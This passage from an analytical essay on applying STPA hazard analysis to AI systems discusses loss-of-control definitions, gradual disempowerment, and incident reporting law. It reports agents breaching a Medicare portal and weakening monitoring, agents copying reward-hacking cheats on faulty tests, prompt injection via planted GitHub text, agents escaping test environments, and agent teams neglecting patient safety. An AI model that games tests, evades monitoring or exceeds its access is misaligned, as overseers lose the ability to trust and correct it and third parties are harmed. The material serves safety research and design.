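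OpenAI's state works well as a hazard. A model that keeps running after an order to stop may do nothing harmful for an hour, but in a worst-case environment, such as a hospital network, people could die. Engineers can also design against this state, for instance with a power switch that the model cannot reach. They would only have to replace "reliably" with something testable, such as "the model keeps running for more than 60 seconds after an authorised order to stop".

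OpenAI's text needs one correction before anyone uses it this way. In one place, it lists evading a developer's controls as part of loss of control, and in another it describes evasion as something that loss of control "could result in". A hazard has to come before the loss, so designers have an earlier state to prevent only if evasion is a result of loss of control rather than part of it.

The outcome in the 2025 report could serve as a loss in its own right, even if nobody has died yet. Many people would find it unacceptable for humanity to lose control of powerful systems for good, and STPA requires no more than that. But permanence is awkward to model. Formally, control is permanently lost in state $s$ if

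$$\text{no run of } M \text{ that starts at } s \text{ reaches a state in which people have control.}$$

This is a claim about what could still happen, and it has the same weakness as the claim that train passengers can get out in an emergency. Suppose a rough model allows the operators to cut the power in any state. Then control is never permanently lost in that model, and any hazard list is complete for this loss, even an empty one. In the real system, the AI may have copied itself to computers that the operators can't switch off. A model that allows more behaviour than the real system is normally the cautious choice, but here the extra behaviour includes ways to regain control that don't exist. Adding a deadline fixes this, as it does for the train. "People have tried for 30 days to regain control and have not succeeded" is true or false of each run. This definition would include some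 cases in which control returned on day 31, but that seems acceptable.

Whether control has been lost also depends on whose control is meant. A model that serves its user faithfully while deceiving its developer has evaded the control of one of them, which is enough for SB 53. But the user still controls it, so it would not meet the 2025 report's description of a system outside anyone's control.

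The versions that treat loss of control as a matter of degree describe abilities. OpenAI's three tiers run from a model that deceives only in narrow situations when heavily prompted to one that outperforms the best human experts, works alone for long periods and cannot be reliably monitored. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except those for AI self-improvement. A model in the top tier might be on a disconnected computer and fully under control. Much of what the tier describes is also what customers want to buy, so treating it as a hazard would repeat the mistake of calling an aircraft hazardous because it is in the air. No product needs the ability to escape monitoring, but that is still an ability rather than an event.

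Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has a level at which the company "cannot rule out" that a model without additional safeguards could significantly undermine human control. This criterion describes the limits of the company's knowledge as much as it describes the model. Meeting it is a good reason to add safeguards, but it is too indirect to serve as a loss or a hazard.

### Harm without an incident

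Some possible harms would never produce an incident to report. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they depend on human participation. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems gradually take over these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want. Competition would push each firm and government to keep replacing people, and people who lost influence in one area would find it harder to resist losing it in others. In this account, humanity could permanently lose its influence over its future without any AI system rebelling or seizing power.

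Critics reply that people with capable and loyal AI advisers would see this coming and use their remaining influence to stop it. The reply has some force, because a slow process leaves time to react, but it holds only if people could act together. A company that knows automation is weakening everyone's position may still automate if its rivals do, and excellent advice would not change its incentives.

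SB 53 does not cover gradual disempowerment, because it involves no single incident, crime or evasion, and a loss of influence is not damage to property. One criterion for tracking a harm under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is that it be "instantaneous or irremediable". Gradual disempowerment would become irremediable only at the end, when tracking it would no longer help.

It is also hard to say where the loss begins. People delegate decisions all the time, and someone who lets software file a tax return has not been disempowered. A workable definition of the loss might be that people can no longer change the decisions of the institutions that govern them. This is vague, but it separates delegation from disempowerment, because a person who delegates a task can take it back.

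Gradual change has one advantage for a hazard analyst. Suppose $x$ is the share of important public decisions that humans could still reverse, and that it falls continuously from 1. Then

$$x(0)=1 \ \text{ and } \ x(T)<0.1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x(t)=0.8 \ \text{ for some } t<T.$$

If the loss is $x<0.1$, the single hazard "$x$ has fallen to 0.8" is a complete hazard list, whatever causes the decline. The choice of 0.8 is arbitrary but harmless, since a gradual decline must pass through it before reaching the loss. A sudden catastrophe may not pass through any such intermediate value.

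Nobody knows how to measure human influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking indicators such as AI's share of the economy, but an economy could be highly automated and still under firm democratic control. A warning based on the wrong indicator may come too late or not at all. Researchers would help more by finding out how to measure human influence than by agreeing on what level of it should cause concern.

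OpenAI has the same difficulty with harmful manipulation, a less sweeping harm. Its governance framework includes election interference and the undermining of democratic processes, but has no worked-out tiers for them. OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and considers monitoring after release more useful than testing before it.

### Where to put the precision

One response to these difficulties is to keep only a few precisely defined losses, such as more than a set number of deaths, and accept that the analysis covers nothing else. Developers can then compare results, and a regulator can tell whether they have complied. It also makes a hazard list easiest to prove complete, because there is little doubt about which runs of the system model end in a loss.

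Another option is to accept vague losses and define the hazards precisely. STPA already works much like this. A team can list "loss of public trust" as a loss without defining trust, provided it then identifies hazardous states that engineers can recognise and prevent. The objection is that no one can prove a hazard list is complete for a vaguely defined loss.

That objection is weaker than it looks. Let $L^+$ contain every outcome that a reasonable person might count as the loss, and $L$ the outcomes that count on some narrower reading. Then

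$$L\subseteq L^+ \ \text{ and } \ H \text{ complete for } L^+ \quad\Rightarrow\quad H \text{ complete for } L.$$

Any run that reaches $L$ has reached $L^+$ by then, and so has already passed through a hazard. Analysts who use the most generous reading therefore don't have to settle where the boundary lies, but they need broader hazards or more of them, which sometimes makes the list too restrictive to use. For example, if every change of opinion after a conversation with a chatbot might count as manipulation, the only complete hazard list may be one that includes conversation itself. The approach therefore suits losses with unclear boundaries but limited extent.

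Another option is to replace the losses with something easier to measure, usually a capability threshold. Nuclear analysts do something similar when they stop at core damage instead of tracing every accident through to its effects on people. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that Meta make the thresholds in its safety framework measurable and divide them into tiers of risk, and OpenAI's framework already does this for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons.

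A proxy works if the harm can't happen without it. Physics gives good reason to think that a reactor core can't release most of its radioactive material while the fuel stays intact, and analysts know the main exceptions, such as spent fuel stored elsewhere. The case for capability thresholds is reasonably good for a novel biological weapon made by people who lack the skills to make one unaided, but poor for the 120 hospitals, where a fairly ordinary agent could do great harm by repeating a fairly ordinary attack.

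Capability thresholds add a second proxy, because developers use tests to estimate the capability. OpenAI says that some of its tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them doesn't establish that it has. It treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, and sometimes assumes that a model has crossed a threshold because it can't show otherwise. These precautions are sensible protection against underestimating the capability, but a developer could still choose the wrong capability to measure.

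Of the three approaches, leaving the losses vague and defining the hazards precisely seems the best starting point for a top-down analysis. Precise loss thresholds seem better kept for legal duties, and proxies for decisions that developers must make before anyone has used the model.

### A minor breach that was "completely unacceptable"

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed public and non-public files. The government learned of the breach only in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said at the time that no personal information was believed to have been accessed (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). Information Age reported in November that Albanese had called the direct effects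 minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

Both judgements can be right. Albanese complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*), and three other government systems may also have been compromised (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). A government can reasonably object that a foreign company's software entered its systems and that nobody told it for months, even if the files turned out to be of little interest.

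The breach falls far below all the thresholds above. It may well satisfy the part of SB 53's definition about unsupervised cyberattacks, but it caused no deaths and far less than a billion dollars of damage. It probably would not have counted as a "critical safety incident", the Act's term for what developers must report. Three of the four kinds of incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

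The Australian government might not have learned of even a reportable incident. Developers must report to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to New York's new office within 72 hours once that state's law takes effect. The Californian office may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. That list does not include foreign governments or the owner of the system that the AI broke into.

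The Medicare breach falls outside the definition because lawmakers were looking for catastrophes. Critics of crisp definitions say that precision leaves harms out, but a precise definition could have covered this breach, since whether an agent has opened a non-public file without permission is at least as clear a question as whether it has "materially contributed" to 51 deaths. An analyst who began by listing stakeholders, as Leveson and Thomas advise, might well have included the owners of third-party computer systems and listed "unauthorised access to government files" as a loss.

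OpenAI had proposed something similar a month before the breach became public. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that the company asked California to extend SB 53 to "serious incidents", which it defined by whether a model had bypassed a third party's security rather than by deaths or money. Under this definition, a hazard would be reported before it became a large loss. The rule would have covered the Medicare breach, and it would apply from the first hospital break-in instead of the 120th.

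*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends that California widen incident reporting and create a power to order emergency shutdowns. The recommendations, which are not yet law, follow what it describes as dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a review of SB 53 a year after it passed, also says that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

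Defenders of narrow definitions can answer that every industry chooses which losses to count. The NRC's reactor study leaves out sabotage, which is not dishonest because the study states the omission. Core damage frequency also excludes a plant worker's fall from a ladder, which workplace safety rules cover. California likewise has separate laws on privacy, deepfakes, fraud and companion chatbots, so a definition of AI catastrophe does not have to include every harm those laws address.

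The answer is convincing when somebody else is responsible for the harm that was left out. It does not help with gradual disempowerment, which no agency has a duty to look for, and until September it did not help Australia. It also depends on people revisiting the choice as they learn more. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not the definition of "catastrophic risk". New York's office must publish annual reports from 2028 with any changes it recommends to the law as a whole, so it could propose a different set of losses.

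## Does the system model hold when components are learned?

A hazard list can be no better than the system model behind it, however carefully people define the losses. Engineers can check the model of a train door or an aircraft brake against drawings, wiring and code. A *learned component*, such as the network that detects pedestrians for a self-driving car or a language model that manages someone's email, gets its behaviour from training and not from a written specification, so engineers have no equivalent document to check the model against.

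*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a small system of this kind. It is a calendar agent, a language model that acts through software tools, and it resolves clashes between appointments. It has three tools, to list events, change an event and send an email. In the example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting, and its email to the user's colleagues reveals the details of the appointment. No attacker is involved, and all three tools work properly.

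### What a control structure takes as known

An STPA control structure specifies who the controllers are, what commands they can give, which variables they base their decisions on, and where the system ends. Analysts who rely on it usually also assume that certain parts act independently and that the description will stay true. A learned component can invalidate all four specifications and both assumptions.

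*Controllers.* Leveson and Thomas draw commands as arrows pointing down and feedback as arrows pointing up. A language model receives both as text, so feedback can act as a command. Doshi and colleagues cite a case on the code-sharing site GitHub in which someone planted instructions in text that an agent would read, and the agent then read private files and published their contents. Whoever planted the instructions was in effect a controller, though the agent's owner would never have drawn them as one.

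*Commands.* The train-door controller has four commands. The calendar agent has three, but one sends any text the model produces. Some agents can also run code, so a single command can do what nearly any other command can do.

A controller makes decisions using its *process model*, its internal picture of what it controls. In ordinary software, as Leveson notes, this picture may be held in program variables, so an engineer can check whether the program registers that the train is moving. Training a component doesn't produce a list of such variables, so an analyst can draw a box marked "process model" for the calendar agent but has to guess whether it includes "this appointment is private".

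The system model can also become inaccurate when a learned component changes how it works but its outputs look the same. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes a hypothetical agent that flags conversations containing terms associated with bomb threats. During use, the agent learns that other patterns predict threats better and starts to rely on them. If its supervisors then order it to return to the original terms, they may make a loss more likely.

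Every new tool widens the system boundary by extending what the agent can affect. Hazards often come from combinations of tools. Reading a private file and publishing a page are each harmless alone, but an agent that does one after the other can expose the file's contents. Three tools form six ordered pairs, and 30 tools form 870. Agents can also find connections that are missing from the system model. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes unwanted behaviour that seems to have spread through a swarm of agents via a message board they had discovered.

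Leveson and Thomas criticise older methods for assuming that components behave the same way alone as they do within the whole. STPA does not start from this assumption of independence, but analysts reintroduce it whenever they rely on one agent to check another. Copies of a model have the same *weights* (the numbers set by training), so they share any faults that training left in them.

Retraining can change a learned model's behaviour all at once, including behaviour that nobody meant to change, whereas a brake valve wears slowly and an inspector can measure the wear. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applied STPA to an STPA tool built around a language model and identified related hazards. For example, the tool may attribute two parts of an analysis to different model versions without notice, or the principles that guide the model may change between runs.

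### Are the four categories still useful?

One objection to using STPA on language models is that the four categories of unsafe control action may still cover everything a model might do, but nearly all of it falls under one category, "giving the command leads to a hazard". If so, the categories no longer help analysts decide where to look.

The sceptic is right to grant the first point. The proof that the categories are exhaustive allows a command to carry any content, and the text of an email is simply a very long piece of content. There is a great deal of it to consider, though. If an email has 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, the number of possible emails is

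$$10{,}000^{100}=10^{400}.$$

In any one context, "not given" covers only one behaviour, sending nothing. Almost all the harmful emails fall under "given", because a message that reveals someone's medical treatment does harm whenever it arrives. Unlike an email, an order to open the train doors has no content, so an engineer can give each row of the table one verdict.

Leveson and Thomas do subdivide "given" for commands that have content, by asking whether the command is too weak, too strong or in the wrong direction. This works well for brakes, but an email has no direction, and one word can leak a secret. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) adds four subcategories for machine learning: wrong, invalid, incomplete and perturbed. It puts all four under "given", which supports the sceptic, since this was the category that needed more detail. But the new labels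 don't help much. "Wrong" is as uninformative here as "unsafe" is in a hazard description. "Perturbed" describes how the content came about, so perturbed content may also be wrong or incomplete.

The other categories are still more useful than one would expect from counting possible emails. Doshi and colleagues derive two requirements for the calendar agent. Its emails must leave out private information, which concerns what the agent sends. It must also promptly tell every attendee about a change, which covers emails that are never sent or are sent too late. An attendee who isn't told will turn up at the wrong time, however good the other emails were.

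The objection is much stronger for an agent whose main tool runs code, because that one command can send an email, delete the calendar or start another agent. Analysts learn very little from asking what happens if the agent does not run any code unless they have already specified what the code should achieve. The usefulness of the categories therefore depends partly on how engineers divide up the agent's access, and analysts can learn more from them when the tools are narrow.

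Analysts can also make "given" manageable by dividing it according to the losses. For privacy, they can ask whether an email contains private information and whether the recipient is entitled to see it. The answers divide all $10^{400}$ emails into four groups, only one of which is hazardous. This division is complete only for privacy, so it would not identify an email that gives the wrong room number as hazardous. Analysts need separate questions for each loss, and someone or something still has to decide whether a particular text is private.

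### How copies of a model affect one another

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether agents that rarely cheat alone will cheat after seeing another agent do so. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most of them running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent had to write a program and could run a set of tests on it. One test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

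Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' programs, each labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

These numbers would badly mislead anyone who assumed independence. Suppose harm occurs only if all four agents in a team cheat. If each did so independently with a probability of 7%, the probability of harm would be

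$$0.07^4\approx0.00002.$$

But suppose the first agent works alone, and the other three see its accepted cheat and each follow with a probability of 94%. Then the probability is

$$0.07\times0.94^3\approx0.06,$$

about 2,400 times as high.

Two valves from a bad batch share a fault that engineers can find by testing one of them. But testing one copy of gpt-5.6-luna alone would have given 7% and would not have revealed the 94%. A small change in the surroundings could also make a large difference. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence saying that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team members when it was removed. An analyst might easily have described both situations in the same words.

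Copies of a model don't share every weakness, however. In another experiment, a second copy of gpt-5.6-luna reviewed the submissions and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too, although nearly all the cheats were labelled as rejected. Accurate reviews didn't stop the cheating from spreading, because the record still showed other agents how to cheat.

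Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw its six neighbours' latest programs without labels. One planted agent in each network always cheated. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but their warnings kept it at 12%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

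The results depend heavily on the model. With one accepted cheat in the record, the share of agents that cheated rose from 9% to 86% for gpt-4.1, but only from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it would start in ordinary use.

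Agents in teams may also neglect things that a single agent would do. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight programming agents running on the same model.

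The agents had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. They couldn't do both, so they had to choose between the two targets. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the target, would cost an average of $1,445 per patient even with no false alarms.

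With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. An analyst therefore can't assume that a model's gap on one task will hold on another.

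Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They used a language model to record from the transcripts whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Across the models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after controlling for these three behaviours. This evidence is good but not conclusive. The language model had access to each run's outcome, although it was instructed not to reason backwards from it. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

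Group chats and peer review did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work. STPA could have suggested making one agent responsible, since Leveson and Thomas warn about diffusion of responsibility when several controllers share a process, but it could not have predicted how large the gap would be.

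### Is a language model just another fallible operator?

STPA's defenders can reply that the method never assumed well-behaved components. Leveson and Thomas state that a control structure "does not assume obedience", and they include pilots and air traffic controllers in their diagrams. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which applies STPA to AI, allows a controller to be an algorithm, a person or an organisation. Pilots have no written specification either, but analysts still give them responsibilities, work out what feedback they need, and ask what happens if they do the wrong thing. Analysts can do the same for a language model.

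This is a strong reply, and the experiments partly support it. Vaid compares the spread of cheating to people's tendency, shown in research, to copy what they see others in a group doing. Any building-site manager would also recognise the remedy of putting one agent in charge of safety.

But control structures rely on unstated assumptions about people that don't hold for language models. Two pilots with the same training have different experience, so one may notice what the other misses, whereas agents running on the same model start out identical. A pilot also can't write new software between two commands or work in 256 places at once, so analysts have never had to rule these out. People change slowly, so decades of research on pilots' errors remain useful, but a new version of a model can make last year's tests obsolete.

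In other ways, language models are easier to study than people. Vaid typically ran 84 agents in each condition, sometimes changing only one line of the record. No pilot could fly the same landing 84 times without remembering the earlier attempts. Bad habits can also be easier to remove than they are in employees, because a fresh agent can continue the work without the earlier conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first problem had an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so ending the conversation had removed most of the effect.

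A learned component also affects the people who supervise it. Leveson argues that operators increasingly monitor automation instead of controlling equipment directly, and make mistakes because they are confused about the state of the system. She expects AI to make this worse. Adding a language model to a plant may therefore invalidate what analysts assumed about the operators, even if the plant keeps the same operators.

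### Looking inside the component

Analysts could try to describe the learned component better, starting with the process that produced it. Qi, Dong and colleagues surveyed 31 papers that used STPA on systems with learned components and found that 29 modelled only the system in operation. Their method, DeepSTPA, adds control loops for preparing the data or the training environment, and for training, evaluating and deploying the model. It also treats the layers of a neural network as parts of the control structure.

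They apply it to an emergency brake trained by *reinforcement learning*, which rewards good actions during training. One unsafe control action is a developer designing an incomplete reward. If the developer forgets a secondary goal, the trained brake may give the wrong signal on the road. An analysis that begins when the car leaves the factory does not list that mistake. The approach is promising because developers' decisions are ordinary human actions, which a company can document and review whatever happens inside the network.

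But the evidence for DeepSTPA is thin. Qi and colleagues rate it as identifying hazards "comprehensively" and standard STPA "partially", without an independent test of what either method missed. They acknowledge that DeepSTPA is slower and more complicated. A company that buys a model from a supplier may not know enough about its training to use the method.

Some of the same researchers had earlier adapted HAZOP, the method used in chemical plants. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues, 2022) presents HILLS, which analyses the whole system, the development process and the inside of the network separately. Its example is an underwater robot that has to find its dock. If people mislabel the training images, the network becomes less accurate, and the robot may misjudge what is in front of it and fail to turn away from an obstacle.

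That chain is easy to follow, but linking the three levels in general is much harder. HILLS can match findings that use the same guide word, such as "no action" by the robot and "no localisation" by the software. HILLS acknowledges that this works only in the ideal case, because experts may choose different words for the same problem. HILLS also suggests a network of conditional probabilities, but leaves its practical use as an open challenge. The missing link is a serious problem for top-down analysis, because analysts need to trace a hazard down to the training decisions that could cause it, and a list of possible labelling errors doesn't show which ones lead to a collision.

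*Interpretability* research takes a more direct approach by studying what a trained network computes. If it could recover a component's process model, analysts would have the list of variables that training did not provide. Vaid tried something like this for one variable in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to find out whether an accepted cheat affects the model in the same way as a statement that cheating is allowed.

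The method was a *difference-of-means probe*. Such a probe compares the network's average internal activity in two situations, here working alone ($\bar a_0$) and being told that cheating is permitted ($\bar a_1$). The difference gives a direction, $w=\bar a_1-\bar a_0$, and researchers can measure how far some other activity $a$ has moved along it:

$$\text{score}=\frac{w\cdot(a-\bar a_0)}{w\cdot(\bar a_1-\bar a_0)}.$$

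A score of 0 means the activity resembles working alone, and a score of 1 means it resembles having permission. Agents that saw the accepted cheat scored 0.49 on average, so the record moved the activity about halfway from working alone to having permission.

An STPA analyst would want this kind of variable, and no engineer had written it into the model. But agents that saw the same cheat without labels scored 0.35, and the uncertainty ranges of the two figures overlap, so most of the change came from seeing the cheat rather than from its acceptance. The score also doesn't prove that this internal activity caused the cheating. Researchers could test that by changing the activity directly and checking whether the behaviour changes too.

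The more basic limit on a completeness claim is that Vaid had to choose the variable before looking for it. A probe can confirm that the model represents "cheating is permitted", but it can't show that the list of variables the model represents is complete. Even if analysts knew what every neuron responds to, they would still have to work out which combinations produce a dangerous action.

The models' written reasoning has similar limits. Agents often explained their cheating by citing the record, for example "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". Vaid treats the experiments with different labels as stronger evidence than these explanations, because written reasoning can leave out the real causes of a model's behaviour.

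### Limiting what the component can do

Analysts can avoid many of these problems by assuming that the learned component may do anything its access allows. This is an over-approximation, so a hazard list that is complete under the assumption stays complete however the component was trained. The assumption also covers correlated agents, as long as the model lets all of them misbehave at once. Analysts don't need to know whether the chance of cheating is 7% or 94% unless they want to calculate a probability.

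Doshi and colleagues apply this approach to the calendar agent. They propose that separate software check every tool call before it takes effect. The software would block emails that contain information private to someone other than the recipient, and require one email to each attendee after every change. It would ask the user only about doubtful cases. They tested the idea in Alloy, a formal modeling language whose analyzer examines every possible run up to a fixed length. Without these rules, the analyzer quickly found a run that leaked private data. It found none once the rules were added, and the agent could still move a meeting and tell the attendees.

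The guarantee covers runs up to that length with those tools, and it depends on correct labels. If nothing marks the medical appointment as private, the software will let the email through. Access is also hard to define. The agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal obtained access that nobody had meant to give it, and in October 2026 OpenAI described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's monitoring. "Anything its access allows" therefore has to include whatever the agent could gain by exploiting weaknesses, and the checks have to run where the agent cannot alter them. Analysts may then be able to rule out few hazards for an agent that can run code and use the internet.

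Another option is to restrict the conditions in which the component operates. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a camera can't pick out a pedestrian against a low sun. Manufacturers can reduce these dangers by limiting the *operational design domain*, the roads, speeds and weather in which an automated system may drive.

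Such a limit can also repair a hazard list. Suppose the list $H$ is complete for every run that stays within the domain $D$. Add "the system is operating outside its domain" as a hazard. Then, for every run $(s_0,\dots,s_n)$ that ends in a loss,

$$s_i\in H\ \text{ or }\ s_i\notin D\quad\text{for some } i<n,$$

provided that the system doesn't leave the domain at the very moment of the loss. The new hazard resembles an "everything else" category, but a car can detect rain or compare its position with a map. It can then slow down or stop before anything goes wrong.

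For language models, the closest equivalent is a narrow task. Doshi and colleagues chose a calendar agent because they think a general-purpose agent's scope is too wide for precise safety requirements. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes a more flexible limit. If a model is more capable or autonomous than its safeguards were designed for, the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict what the model does.

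Detection is the difficult part, because no sensor detects unfamiliar text the way a rain sensor detects rain. In Vaid's experiments, one sentence about how tests work separated the agents that rarely cheated from those that often did, and few engineers would think to include that sentence when defining a domain. Stopping can also be unsafe. If the calendar agent halts after moving a meeting but before sending the emails, the attendees will show up at the old time.

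A narrow task at least makes more of the assumptions checkable. Leveson recommends recording the assumptions a design's safety depends on and watching for signs that they no longer hold, since most accidents follow some change. For the calendar agent, a simple program could check daily that the agent still has only three tools, that the supplier has not replaced the model, and that no other agent can edit the calendar. No such program could check that the agent will always recognise a private appointment, so the design should not depend on the agent doing so.

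## What have top-down analyses of AI systems found?

Since 2024, researchers have applied top-down methods, mostly STPA, to several AI systems. They have found plausible dangers that tests of a model alone would miss, such as a company ordering a shutdown too late. Their hazard lists differ a good deal even for similar systems, and most of them say their results are incomplete.

### An agent that might leak its employer's code

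Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, analysed a hypothetical scenario from an earlier sketch of a safety case, in which a language-model agent runs experiments inside an AI company. The agent can edit code and browse the web, and the company doesn't know whether to trust it. Mylius treats the whole company as the system and divides it into 13 entities, including people, models and software. The internet is outside the system boundary.

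Mylius lists six losses, all to the company: intellectual property, research productivity, reputation, money, legal compliance and operational capacity. Mylius analyses only the first. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to begin by listing everyone with a stake in the system, which here would include anyone harmed by whoever obtained the code. Mylius acknowledges that a full analysis might add losses such as compromised national security.

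The 18 hazards come from a threat model that Mylius assumes already exists, and the paper lists four of them. One is that the agent sends sensitive data to outsiders. The other three, such as creating an unauthorised communication channel, are largely ways of doing that. All four are actions by the agent, whereas Leveson and Thomas's handbook requires hazards to be states of the system. The handbook also suggests a limit of about ten hazards, well below 18.

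Defining the hazard as sending the data out has a different drawback. The company has already lost the code once an outsider has it, so designers have almost no earlier state to prevent. "The agent can reach both sensitive code and an unmonitored connection" would describe an earlier state. All four printed hazards concern the agent, so none would cover an employee who copied the code. At best, such a list is complete for intellectual property lost through the agent, which is the threat Mylius set out to study.

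Mylius then applies the four STPA categories. The paper lists 15 unsafe control actions for four of the company's control actions, and follows four of the 15 to one loss scenario each. In one scenario, which testing the model would not reveal, the security team detects a leak but delays the shutdown because of commercial pressure to finish the research, and lacks the authority to overrule the research managers.

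Mylius compared the STPA results with the original safety-case sketch, which did not aim to be exhaustive. The paper concludes that STPA can find causes that unstructured methods may miss, and adds that other systematic methods might do as well. The example supports that modest claim. Mylius also argues that without a systematic method, nobody can be highly certain of having missed nothing significant, and outlines a way to build safety cases from STPA results. But even if a systematic method is necessary for such certainty, it may not be enough. In this analysis, only the four categories are complete, and only for the control actions in the diagram.

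### A second analysis of a similar agent

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* examines an AI coding agent at a generic developer, reconstructed from public documents. It also lists six losses, all from the developer's point of view. Four roughly match Mylius's. The other two are a breach of the company's ethical standards or safety policies, and the loss of human control over the company's infrastructure or code. Mylius's "loss of operational capacity" is close to this loss of control, but a company could remain fully operational after people had lost control of its systems.

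The paper leaves out deaths and other losses to society, on the grounds that mixing the two levels would blur the system boundary. This keeps the analysis manageable, but even a complete list of these hazards would omit some of the ways the agent could hurt the public.

The eight hazards follow the handbook more closely. Nearly all of them are states, such as the agent having more permissions than its task requires, or working faster than people can detect and stop a problem. Engineers can design against these states without predicting what the agent would do.

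The control structure has three controllers (a software engineer, a safety team and the agent) and seven control actions, for which the paper lists 22 unsafe control actions. Its table has a cell for each of the seven actions under each of four categories, and nine of the 28 cells are blank. Some blanks are correct because the category doesn't apply. For example, an order to switch off an agent has no duration. But the safety team can replace a harmful answer with one from a trusted model, and the table has no entry for doing this too late. The paper acknowledges that it covers only a subset of the unsafe control actions. If it gave a reason for every blank, readers could tell which ones the analysts had considered.

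A language model then produced about 250 loss scenarios, which the researchers checked. Another instance of the model grouped them into 35 types. The paper treats these as candidates and calls its results "exploratory rather than exhaustive".

The researchers applied two other methods to the same system. With one, they looked for gaps in how published documents describe a developer's governance. The documents name someone who can authorise wider use of a model before a full audit, but nobody with the matching authority to restrict it. With the other, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, they looked for harm that arises from ordinary variation in how people and machines work, and identified four patterns. In one, several safeguards gradually weaken together because busy people make small adjustments that each seem reasonable.

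All four patterns fall under hazards already on the list of eight, so the extra method added causes but no hazards. This is what one would expect if the list of hazards were complete but the list of causes were not. It is only weak evidence of completeness, though, because the same team ran all three methods in parallel and matched the patterns to the hazards itself.

### Other STPA studies

*From Silos to Systems* covers three systems: an alarm that predicts sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin controller, and image generators used for storyboards. Its 14 losses extend well beyond physical safety to include loss of creativity and diversity. The researchers drew nine control diagrams after talking to developers and users, and checked the hazards against published work and with experts. They call their types of loss scenario "not exhaustive".

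They also say that listing losses first cannot ensure that analysts are exhaustive, but it makes omissions visible and open to challenge. For example, their table lists loss of patient privacy for the sepsis alarm but not for the insulin controller, although both use medical data. There may be a good reason for the difference, but a reader can see it and question it.

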